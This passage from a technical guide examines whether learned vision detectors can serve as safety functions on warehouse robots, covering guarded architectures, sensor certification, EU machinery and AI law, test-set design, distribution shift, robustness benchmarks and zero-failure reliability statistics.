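The detector can also serve as an added layer that can slow or stop the robot but can't cancel a stop that the scanner has triggered. It might notice the arm above the scanner's plane. *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* (Beckers, 2025), an article in the journal of Germany's accident insurers, recommends this use for now. German test bodies have written a test principle under which such assistance systems may only supplement existing safety functions and formally contribute nothing to the required risk reduction.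 DGUV likewise rules out counting AI assistance as a safety function. So if the risk to the reaching arm is too high with the scanner alone, the designer can't count the camera toward reducing it, and the robot needs a lower speed or another certified sensor.

Beckers writes that an added layer must not create new hazards. An abrupt stop could be one, for example when the camera mistakes a coat on a hook for a person. Beckers also warns that the public image of AI can influence what users expect, so the system has to make its limits clear. Workers who have often seen the robot stop for a raised arm may begin to rely on it to stop.

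In the boldest design, the detector is the safety function, and nothing else on the robot would detect a person in time. This saves the cost of a scanner and allows the robot to keep different distances from people and pallets. It may also suit outdoor work, where Beckers thinks AI can help machines run safely without constant interruptions. But the builder has to show that the detector misses fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁸ of encounters, minus the shares for the brakes and controller. A lighter, slower robot might need only PL b, whose limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour equals 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. That is ten times as lenient, but still allows only one miss in two million encounters.

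### A simple channel that can override the complex one

A guarded architecture combines a complex channel that drives the robot with a simple, thoroughly checked channel that can stop it. In the warehouse robot, it works as follows:

1. The camera, detector and planner work out a speed and direction.
2. The laser scanner checks its protective field without using any data from the camera.
3. A safety controller passes the planner's command to the motors only while the field is clear.
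4. If something enters the field, the safety controller cuts the drive power and applies the brakes. The planner can't cancel the stop.

The builder can then concentrate the proof on the simple channel. Like the guard door, the scanner has a specification that a tester can check. The scanner must detect a test object of a stated size and darkness anywhere in the field. Developers can retrain the detector every week without repeating this proof, as long as no version of the detector can influence the safety controller.

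Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes three related designs from TR 5469. Supervisory controls limit what the AI can command. They could hold the warehouse robot to 0.43 m/s at the end of a rack, even if the planner commands a higher speed. Backup systems that don't use AI take over when the AI component fails, but a runtime monitor must first detect the failure. In redundant voting, several AI models process the same input and the system rejects an output that differs from the rest.

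A guard protects people only from hazards that its own sensor can detect, and only if it detects them early enough. It also needs a safe action to take. A warehouse robot on a level floor can stop. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so its guard would have to do something else, such as climb away from the obstacle. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes how a humanoid robot that loses power falls over, endangering anyone nearby.

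### When both channels miss

Redundancy means having more than one channel that can do the same job. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each miss a person in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and either can stop the robot. If their misses are independent, both miss the person in 1 encounter in a million (0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001).

The multiplication is wrong if a single cause can defeat both channels, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose that low sun shines through the loading door in 1% of encounters, and that each channel misses 5% of people in the glare. If each still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, it must miss about 1 in 2,000 the rest of the time. The chance that both miss then depends on how their misses coincide:

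| How the misses are related | Calculation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with no shared cause | 0.001² | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Glare makes misses likelier in both channels, but they still miss independently | 0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² | About 1 in 40,000 |
| In glare, both channels miss the same people | 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005² | About 1 in 2,000 |

In the worst of these cases, the second sensor only halves the number of misses. Testing the sensors separately would not reveal the problem, because each misses 1 in 1,000 in every row. Testers have to expose both sensors to the same encounters and count how often both miss, especially in conditions that could affect both.

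Even if both channels missed the same encounter only once in a million encounters, that rate would be 20 times the warehouse robot's limit of 1 in 20 million. Two fully independent channels would meet the limit if each missed no more than about 1 encounter in 4,500.

The result also depends on how the robot combines the channels. If either channel can stop the robot, their false alarms add up. Requiring both channels to report a person before the robot stops reduces false alarms, but the robot then fails to stop whenever either channel misses the person. If the misses are independent, that happens in about 1 encounter in 500, twice as often as with a single channel.

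Channels that work in different ways share fewer causes of failure. Two identical cameras running the same model would probably both miss the kneeling worker. Two different models trained on the same images might also both miss the worker, which limits what voting can achieve. Glare doesn't affect ultrasound, but the same rack blocks every sensor on the robot, and all of them may depend on the same battery.

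ISO 13849 deals with common-cause failures through a checklist. Designers score their countermeasures, such as separate wiring and different technologies, and must reach at least 65 points out of 100. The checklist was made for control hardware, and a good score doesn't show that two detectors miss different people.

### Certified sensors and an inspected concept

Several makers offer 3D sensors or cameras for safety functions. Some only measure the distance to whatever is in front of them, while others have to recognise a person. A distance sensor responds to any object in its field, so its developers don't have to specify what a person looks like.

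SICK's *safeVisionary2* (2023) describes a distance-measuring camera. It sends out infrared light and calculates distances from the time the reflections take to return, a method called time of flight. The camera signals the machine when any object enters its protective field, which extends up to 4 metres. SICK rates the camera at PL c and SIL 1. Techman Robot, which makes robot arms, lists it for indoor use with a response time of at least 55 milliseconds. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* gives typical uses as guarding the sides of a turning vehicle and detecting the upper body of someone leaning over a robot arm.

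The camera's PL c rating doesn't cover its 3D measurement output. A builder could feed these measurements to a learned detector, but SICK warns that the output "does not meet the requirements for use in safety functions", so the rating doesn't extend to a detector that uses them.

The warehouse robot needs PL d. Electromag's *SaveVisionary2 safety camera*, a distributor's product page, states that two of the cameras together can reach that level. The second camera helps if the first breaks down, but two identical cameras side by side are exposed to the same glare and dust. A 4-metre field would also limit the robot to about 1.1 m/s, with the other figures unchanged.

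Sonair intends its ADAR One ultrasonic distance sensor to work as an independent layer beneath cameras and AI, which is the guard's role in a guarded architecture. The sensor covers 180° in both directions and reaches 5 metres, enough for the warehouse robot to drive at about 1.4 m/s. Sonair announced in June 2026 that the certification company exida had certified it for SIL 2 and PL d. New Equipment Digest gives its dangerous failure rate as below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. SICK's PL c camera was available by 2023, so the magazine goes too far in calling the ADAR One the first 3D sensor certified for human–robot safety. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, makes the narrower claim that it is the first to use sound instead of light.

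Sonair's figure covers only dangerous failures of the device itself, so a builder can't use it as a miss rate.

Invanta's NeuraSafe, an AI camera that stops a machine when someone enters a critical zone, does have to recognise people. *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the company's own announcement, reports certification to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, but does not name the certifier or give a miss rate. If the certificate covers the learned detector, a certifier has accepted AI as a safety function, although only at the lowest SIL, which allows a dangerous failure rate up to ten times the warehouse robot's limit.

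NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* describes cameras mounted on the building instead of the robot. In one application, they monitor the inside of a trailer while an autonomous forklift loads it. The forklift drives at full speed when the cameras detect no workers in the area, and its safety functions engage when someone enters. If the detector misses a worker, the forklift could stay at full speed, so safety depends partly on the detector. But such cameras can cover blind corners that no sensor on the robot can see around.

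According to NVIDIA, TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, successfully inspected this safety concept. This means the concept passed an expert's review of how the system is meant to achieve safety. That is a weaker result than a product certificate, which confirms that a particular product meets a named standard at a stated grade. NVIDIA gives no PL or SIL for the forklift application.

All these ratings and results come from makers, distributors or trade publications. Before relying on one, a builder should obtain the certificate or inspection report and check which function it covers and under what conditions.

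### Should AI ever perform a safety function?

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today that safety should never rest on AI. MarketScale, a trade media company, introduces him as chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, a warehouse automation company. He says nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe. He wants AI to handle navigation and routing, with a separate safety layer that follows defined, verifiable logic and works even when the navigation system misreads its surroundings.

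His case is strongest where a conventional sensor can detect the hazard. The builder can then prove the simple sensor channel and has little reason to attempt the much harder proof for the vision detector. His comparison with chatbots that invent facts is weaker, because a detector that misses a kneeling worker has a different fault, which testers can measure.

A safety function based on simple, predictable rules can also fail because of a missing requirement, as one of Bearman's own examples shows. In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Bearman writes that the robot did exactly what it was designed to do, but nobody had considered what it was carrying. He uses the case to argue for a risk assessment at every site.

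However, Invanta reports that customers chose its cameras where fences, laser systems and radar were not sufficient. Invanta has a commercial interest in this claim, but the problem is real. A laser scanner on a field robot in tall maize would stop for the plants, so it can't distinguish a clear path from a person standing in the crop. If the robot has to work near people, its builder must choose between using a learned detector, driving very slowly and keeping people out. Frequent needless stops also pressure engineers to weaken the protection, as they did at Uber.

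Beckers takes a middle position. Neural networks are deterministic at their core, but small changes in conditions can change their decisions. A rigorous proof is therefore difficult at present, though further research and clearer standards are likely to make it possible. This seems a better position than "never", because the answer then depends on evidence about a particular function instead of on the technology. For a PL d function like the warehouse robot's, it currently leads to the same design as Bearman's argument, in which a conventional sensor provides the required protection and the camera adds to it.

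### What the standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition incorporated the separation distance formula from ISO/TS 15066. The standard sets requirements for safety functions such as stopping and speed limits, and a learned detector would have to meet those requirements like any other technology. For warehouse robots in the United States, Bearman points to Part 2 of the R15.08 standard, which requires organisations that deploy the robots to assess the risks at each site before installation.

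IEC 61496 covers sensors that detect people without touching them, such as light curtains and laser scanners. It sorts them into types, which correspond to grades. SICK's Type 2 camera is rated PL c, and the Type 3 scanner in DirectIndustry's catalogue is rated PL d. The scanner can detect surfaces that reflect as little as 1.8% of incoming light, so its specification covers dark clothing. Developers of a learned detector have to discover and test conditions like this themselves.

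IEC TS 62998 helps where no such product standard fits. It deals with safety-related sensors based on new technologies and with systems that combine several sensors, so it is useful for a camera paired with ultrasound. Builders still have to produce their own evidence that the learned part detects people.

TR 5469 addresses AI directly, but it is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods without setting requirements for products to meet. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, for people who build safety-related systems. Part 3, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

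Robot builders can also borrow from ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole development of an AI component, including its data and the argument that it is safe. The method applies well to robots, but the specification builds on the car industry's safety standards, so builders have to replace those standards with their machinery equivalents.

### European machinery law

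The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers factory arms and warehouse robots but excludes road vehicles, agricultural tractors and means of transport by air.

The regulation has a special category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The category also covers such systems when a maker builds them into its own machine. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), this category always requires a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. Protective devices that detect people are in a separate category. Their makers can declare conformity themselves if they fully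 apply harmonised standards, meaning European standards that cover the legal requirements. Otherwise, they also need a notified body.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The warehouse robot's detector learned from images during development, but its parameters no longer change. In an article published by Cristal Standards (2025), Pierrick Balaire of the testing company Intertek argues that such frozen models still count because their behaviour results from learning. Intertek sells AI assurance services, so it would benefit from this reading. The regulation's text partly supports a narrower reading. It requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from an "intended evolution" of the behaviour over the machine's lifetime, which makes little sense for a model that never changes.

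The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide that could help. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors of the Commission's guide had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions by October 2026.

For a person detector sold as a separate safety component, the disagreement currently makes little difference. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows European work safety rules, notes that no harmonised standards under the regulation yet address AI. The maker would therefore need a notified body on either reading.

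The disagreement matters more if a robot builder trains a detector and installs it in its own robot. On Balaire's reading, a notified body has to assess the detector, but on the narrower reading, the builder might need no outside assessment. The builder might then also avoid the EU's special requirements for high-risk AI because, as Beckers explains, an AI safety component in a machine counts as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment.

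If the detector does count as self-evolving, the control system must also keep the robot within its defined task and movement space and allow people to correct the robot at any time. It must allow data about safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the regulation requires this data to be kept for one year. These records could help investigators find out why a robot failed to stop.

Until July 2026, makers of high-risk AI for machines faced having to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the full high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), then moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few of its articles apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation,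 reflecting the AI Act's rules on areas such as data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for them exist, makers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show conformity.

Supporters of the change wanted to avoid assessing the same product twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's lobby group, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in the first year. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

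KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German body that represents work safety interests in standardisation, reports that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. For workers, the main risk is that the European Commission has not yet written the replacement rules. The law requires protection consistent with the AI Act, but EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what those rules contain. Parliament and the member states' governments can block the Commission's text within a set period, but they can't rewrite it.

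The same amendment makes the choice of architecture legally important. AI that serves only to optimise performance or provide convenience doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A detector that only helps the warehouse robot avoid needless stops, with the scanner always active, probably isn't a safety component. If the detector can shrink the scanner's protective field, its failure can injure someone, so the exemption no longer applies.

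## Building test sets and measuring the effect of changed conditions

If the warehouse robot's detector can shrink the scanner's protective field, the builder has to show how rarely the detector misses people. Even a detector that only helps with route planning is of little use if it fails whenever the lamps are dim. Testers measure these failures by running the detector on a test set and counting its errors. A test set is a collection of images or recorded encounters in which someone has marked the correct answers.

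### A test set in place of a specification

Nobody can write a complete specification for "person", so the test set has to serve as part of it. A detector that misses every kneeling worker can get a perfect score unless the test set includes kneeling workers marked as people. Choosing the images is therefore a safety decision, and the builder should record the reasons for it before anyone starts filming.

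Paterson and colleagues want the data to be relevant to the place of use, complete in the conditions it covers, balanced between classes and accurately labelled. Their example is a road-sign detector for British roads. It needs images like those from the car's camera, only signs found in the UK, equal numbers of each sign, and boxes that enclose the whole of a stop sign even if something hides part of it. It also needs samples of every workable combination of rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscuration and damage. The three or four settings they list for each factor give up to 1,728 combinations.

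Meeting these requirements takes compromises. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. Warning signs for particular wild animals are scarce, so the team merges them into one class. This balances the data, but the detector can no longer tell one animal sign from another.

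The team also divides the data by purpose. Developers train the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. Independent testers withhold the verification data until the developers consider the model finished. If the developers saw those results earlier, they would adjust the model after each one and gradually fit it to the test.

### Which situations to cover

Coarser settings reduce the million warehouse scenes counted in the first section to 648, with four postures, three kinds of clothing, three distances, three kinds of light, two backgrounds and three degrees of concealment. If that is still too many to stage, testers can choose scenes so that every pair of settings, such as kneeling and dark clothing, occurs at least once. There are 134 such pairs, and each scene covers 15 of them, so one or two dozen well-chosen scenes can be enough. Those scenes may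 not include a worker in a dark jacket kneeling in dim light, so the team should add any combination of three or more settings that the hazard analysis identified.

Situation coverage measures how much of such a grid the tests have reached:

coverage = situations tested ÷ situations possible.

In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) test a simulated drone that surveys a mine. Five factors with two values each (turning a corner, an obstacle, a waypoint near a wall, darkness and a person's presence) give 32 situations. Their program picks situations at random, marks them in a grid, runs the simulation and logs every safety violation. In total darkness, the drone got round a corner and then hit a bar. The researchers also planted three faults, including a three-second delay in detecting a person, and the program caught all three. They don't report what share of the 32 situations the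 tests covered.

A test set can have high coverage and still miss important situations. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) build a grid of 16 situations for a warehouse vehicle. In their illustrative case, testing never reached the four situations that combine a doorway with an obstacle, so coverage is 12 out of 16, or 75%. They leave those four out of the risk calculation and acknowledge that this can omit rare but dangerous situations. In a safety argument, untested situations should stay in the grid with their risk marked as unknown. The grid also records only whether a human is present, so a test with a standing worker fills the same cell as one with a kneeling worker.

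A grid of test situations can also cover the condition of the camera. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues start from a list of things that degrade car cameras. They keep those that alter the brightness, colour or position of pixels, and give each a few states, such as no scratch, a tolerable scratch or one that impairs detection. Removing impossible combinations leaves 72 situations for manufacturing differences, 36 for ageing, 108 for use, 12 for the environment and 24 for interactions with the rest of the vehicle. Each situation becomes part of a requirement, such as detecting pedestrians from 50 metres away with that degree of degradation.

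The researchers propose this method but haven't tested a model with it. Combining all the factors would give about 81 million situations. The grids total only 252 because they never combine factors from different groups, so a scratched lens (in the use group) never occurs together with low light (in the environment group). The method also leaves out faults that affect only the frame rate or drop images, so a robot builder would need separate tests for a camera that freezes.

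Testers can also check whether the grid is missing any factors. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures from work on road vehicles. One is the share of the operating domain that the recordings cover, and the other is the share of the recordings that the catalogue of situations covers. If 5% of the warehouse recordings fit no cell, perhaps because they show people riding on pallet trucks, the list of factors is incomplete.

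### Near-duplicate images

At 10 images a second, a worker who is in view for 20 seconds appears in 200 images, most of them nearly identical to the next. If a developer shuffles all the images and sets aside a random fifth for testing, about 96% of the test images will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. The detector can then score well by memorising the worker, the jacket and the shelf, so the score is weak evidence of how well it will detect a worker who isn't in the training data.

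The remedy is to hold out whole recordings, and preferably all recordings of some people and sites. The choice depends on what the test is meant to show. If the robot will work in only one warehouse, recordings from later weeks with different workers may be enough. To support a claim about warehouses in general, testers need warehouses that contributed no training data. Three such warehouses provide only three examples of a new site, however many images they supply.

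Robot benchmarks have the same problem. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. *Flex-π* (2026) notes that typical LIBERO evaluations don't separate training from test data, so a near-perfect score mainly shows how well a model fits its demonstrations. A harder version, LIBERO-Plus, changes the scenes, but developers can undermine it by training on the changed scenes. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) left a rival's result out of its comparison because the rival's developers had trained on those scenes.

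### Wrong labels

Labelling errors can make a detector's measured miss rate too low, because people and detectors tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that the test images contain 10,000 workers. The detector misses 50, a true miss rate of 0.5%. The labellers overlook 100, including 30 of the 50 that the detector missed. Testers then count only 20 misses among 9,900 labelled workers, or 0.2%. They also count as false alarms the 70 workers whom the detector found but the labellers overlooked.

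Paterson and colleagues suggest training the labellers and checking random samples of their work. Testers should also look at every case where the detector and the label disagree. This still won't reveal workers whom both the detector and the labeller missed, so a record that doesn't depend on the images helps, such as data from position tags worn by staff during the recordings.

If doubts remain, testers can calculate the result both ways. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports duplicate records for 101 robot tests, three of them with contradictory outcomes. The overall score was 80.01% with all three counted as failures and 80.04% with all three counted as successes, so the conflict hardly mattered. By contrast, 40 doubtful labels among 10,000 workers would leave the miss rate uncertain by 0.4 percentage points, almost as much as the 0.5% in the example.

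### Three kinds of shift

Even an accurate test result describes only the conditions of the test. Let x be an image and y its correct label. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three ways in which the data can change:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
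| Covariate | p(x), how often each kind of image occurs | p(y∣x), the correct label for a given image | The night shift works with half the lamps off |
| Label | p(y), how often each label occurs | p(x∣y), what the images with a given label look like | Fewer people work in the aisles |
| Concept | p(y∣x), the correct label for a given image | p(x), how often each kind of image occurs | A new site rule says that the driver of a pallet truck counts as a person, not as part of the truck |

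In a covariate shift, the correct answer for a given image stays the same, but the detector may make more errors because more of the images are of a kind it handles badly. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as blurred cameras, loosening mounts, heavier fog than expected and moving a product to another country.

A label shift changes the proportion of alarms that are correct. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 99% of images with a person and in 1% of empty ones. If 10% of images contain a person, about 92% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% do, half of its alarms are false, even though the detector is no worse. The warehouse operator may then want to make it less sensitive, which increases misses. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class, such as the first pallet trucks, as a label shift.

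After a concept shift, the old test set gives wrong results because its labels follow the old rule. The images look the same, so comparing them will not reveal the change. Someone has to notice that the rule has changed and relabel the data.

### Missing data or poor learning

Hodge and colleagues, who work at the University of York, also describe three regions in which a model can't be relied on:

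- Outside the operating domain. Their example is a Chinese road sign in front of a car developed for Europe. For the warehouse robot, it might be the snowy yard behind the loading door.
- Inside the domain but not covered by the data, such as a rare sign that appears in only a few training images. Workers kneeling behind pallets could fall into this region.
- Covered by the data but badly learned. A model can fail to learn a particular sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A detector might similarly miss people carrying large boxes, despite hundreds of training examples.

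Each region needs a different remedy. The builder can keep the robot out of the yard, or extend the operating domain to include it and test there. Where data is missing, developers need to record more. Where the model has learned something badly, more of the same images may not help much, and developers may have to change the model or give those errors more weight in training. A failed test doesn't show which remedy applies, so developers have to check how many similar images the training data contained.

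Developers shouldn't take the test set from the same collection as the training data. If nobody filmed a kneeling worker, both sets lack that case, and the detector can still get a perfect score. A test set built from a separate list of factors can expose the gap.

### Adjusting a result to a new mix of conditions

If only the mix of conditions changes, testers can recalculate the overall miss rate without new tests. It is the average of the miss rates in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Suppose the warehouse robot's detector misses people in 0.5% of encounters in bright light and 5% in dim light. These rates are far above the limit for a safety function, so they would be acceptable only if a scanner backed up the detector.

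| Share of encounters in dim light | Calculation | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% | 0.95% |
| 40% | 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5% | 2.3% |

The same detector misses more than twice as many people in the second row as in the first. Reweighting also corrects a test set with equal numbers of every condition, as long as someone has measured how often each condition occurs in the warehouse.

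The calculation assumes that the miss rate within each condition stays the same. If the new lamps also flicker, the 5% miss rate for dim light may no longer apply. The adjusted figure can also rest on little evidence. If 100 of the test's 1,000 encounters were in dim light, the 5% came from five misses, which now account for most of the 2.3%. A later section covers how many encounters a test needs.

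Reweighting cannot provide the miss rate for an untested condition. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen under emergency lighting, which was not tested, and the rest follow the mix in the first row. The detector might miss no one or everyone under emergency lighting, so the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0.94% to 1.94%.

### From corrupted photographs to robot arms

ImageNet-C, published by Hendrycks and Dietterich in 2019, became a template for measuring how much changed conditions affect accuracy. It applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths to a standard collection of photographs. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on familiar images usually had higher accuracy on images from changed conditions too, and the relationship was often nearly linear. The pattern did not hold for some changes.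 Where it did, developers could use ordinary test results to choose the best model for new conditions, although that model would be less accurate there than on the ordinary test.

*Faster-WAM* (2026) compares two robot control models built on the same pretrained video model. They did about equally well on ordinary LIBERO, but on LIBERO-Plus one succeeded in 78.3% of tests and the other in 51.5%. Scores on ordinary LIBERO are now so close to 100% that they no longer separate robust models from fragile ones.

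*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the harder benchmark, which has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. Each variant changes one of seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise or the layout of objects. The table gives success rates for four vision-language-action models. The first two columns are from *LIBERO-Plus*, the third is from *ΔWAM* (2026) and the fourth is from *CogACT2* (2026).

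| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8% | 56.4% | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Starting position | 6.0% | 31.9% | 77.5% | 75.5% |
| Instruction | 58.8% | 79.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Light | 85.0% | 88.7% | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 97.7% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 89.7% | 97.7% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
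| Overall | 53.6% | 69.6% | 85.7% | 89.0% |

Without changes, the first three models succeed in 94% to 97% of tests. Fei and colleagues call the changes that caused the largest drops "modest", but some move the camera up to twice as far away or tens of degrees around the scene. Others turn it by only 2 to 10 degrees, which is closer to what a knock from a pallet might do.

Overall scores need checking as well. *ΔWAM* reports an overall score of 87.8% for its own model, ahead of π0.5. But the average of the model's seven category scores, weighted by the number of tests in each category, is about 82.8%, which would put it behind π0.5.

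Fei and colleagues also found that rewording the instructions reduced performance relatively little, but on some tasks OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. A test that only reworded instructions would have overstated how well the model understood them.

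### Which changes hurt most

On LIBERO-Plus, changes to the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting position lower success rates the most, and changes to light and background lower them the least. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in another model, which succeeded in 61% of tests with a new starting position and 66% with a new viewpoint, but in about 94% or more with new backgrounds or light. On a similar benchmark for two-armed robots, reported in *ΔWAM*, five of the six models did worst when the viewpoint changed.

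One exception to this pattern is *Leap-VLA* (2026), which reports 77.2% for changed viewpoints, better than its model's overall 69.2%. Design can also reduce the problem. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), π0.5 lost 16 percentage points at unfamiliar camera positions, whereas a model designed for different camera arrangements lost 0.8. In Fei and colleagues' initial viewpoint tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a second camera on the arm's wrist, but a version without that camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time.

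LIBERO-Plus leaves out some disturbances. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, in 93,800 simulated runs. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Covering 10%, 20% or 40% of the image had the largest effect, with models keeping on average a third of their usual success rate. Errors in the measured position of the gripper had the next largest effect, followed by motion blur. Under blur, one model kept 69% of its usual success rate and another kept 2%.

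Changes in lighting had little effect on the π0.5 model in LIBERO-Plus, but changes in brightness reduced its success rate by nearly a quarter in LIBERO-MOR. Across all disturbances, its success rate fell by 11 percentage points in LIBERO-Plus and 34 in LIBERO-MOR. An overall robustness score therefore depends on which disturbances the benchmark includes, how strong they are and how it weights them. LIBERO-MOR weights its 22 disturbances equally, so a robot builder should weight the individual results by how often each disturbance occurs at the site.

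Disturbances also reduce success more in combination than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a new viewpoint cuts success from 90% to 60%, and dim light cuts it from 90% to 75%. If each change reduced success by the same factor when combined, the result would be 0.9 × (60/90) × (75/90), or 50%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found lower success than this calculation predicts. This is a good reason to test pairs of changes instead of changing one factor at a time.

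Almost all these results come from simulation, whose limits a later section discusses. The few real-robot tests in *ΔWAM* suggest particular caution about light. When π0.5 had to move cooking ingredients, its average progress score fell from 0.73 in normal light to 0.53 in red light and 0.10 in green. But each figure averages only three trials, and on another robot the same model stacked bowls slightly better under coloured light.

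The results help in choosing test conditions for the warehouse robot: a knocked camera mount, a partly blocked lens, motion blur and combinations of these. They can't show how often its detector would miss a person under these conditions, because they measure whether a robot arm completes a task.

### Do large pretrained models close the gap?

Newer models trained on large datasets show a much smaller drop in success rate between ordinary LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. π0 dropped by about 41 percentage points, and its successor π0.5 dropped by 11. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives a success rate of 91.4% on LIBERO-Plus for the best version of its model.

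Different kinds of training data seem to help with different changes. According to the report, models never trained on large robot collections matched most of the others when the light, background or wording changed, apparently because of their general training on images and text. When the viewpoint changed, large-scale robot data added 16.8 and 34.7 percentage points over two models without it. *Flex-π* reports that the Qwen model reaches only 78.3% overall without its roughly 38,100 hours of robot data.

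Fei and colleagues took a more direct approach, training OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 examples with changed conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting positions. The test used the same kinds of change as the training, so the improvement doesn't show how well the model would perform under other kinds.

A pretrained model may lose robustness when it is adapted to a new job. The two models in *Faster-WAM* started from the same video model but ended up 26.8 percentage points apart. For π0 on LIBERO-Plus, *ΔWAM* lists overall scores of 53.6% from earlier work and 69.4% from a rerun. The corresponding scores for changed viewpoints are 13.8% and 61.0%. A builder who adapts a pretrained model therefore has to test the adapted version.

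### When nobody knows what the model was trained on

Suppose the warehouse robot's builder adapts a pretrained vision model whose maker doesn't disclose the training images. A good score on a public test set is weak evidence, because the model may have been trained on the test images. The builder can avoid this problem by recording new encounters after the model's release and keeping the recordings private.

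The builder also can't count how many kneeling workers the original training data contained. This makes it hard to tell whether a miss comes from missing data or poor learning, and hard to argue that the training data covered the operating domain. Paterson and colleagues' safety argument includes a claim that the development data were sufficient, and they note that their method is mainly for traditional models, not generative ones. The builder can still document the images used for adaptation, but the safety argument has to rely much more on the verification data.

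The builder can still make a narrow claim based on measurements at sites that supplied no data for the adaptation. The claim would give the number of encounters under each condition and the number of people missed, for a particular version of the detector with a particular camera. If nobody tested the detector on a kneeling worker under emergency lighting, the size of the original training set doesn't justify a claim about that case.

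## Turning test results into a reliability figure

If the warehouse robot's detector finds every person in a test, its true miss rate may still be too high, because the test may not have included anyone it would miss. Testers can calculate how high the rate could be from the number of independent chances the detector had to fail, which is usually far smaller than the number of images.

### What a test without failures proves

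Let p be the probability that the detector misses a person in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, testers reject every value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the zero-failure rule. It gives the length of test that each claim needs:

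| Claim | Encounters without a miss | Hours at 20 encounters an hour |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 miss in 1,000, for a supporting layer | 3,000 | 150 |
| At most 1 in 2 million, for PL b | 6 million | 300,000 |
| At most 1 in 20 million, for PL d | 60 million | 3 million |

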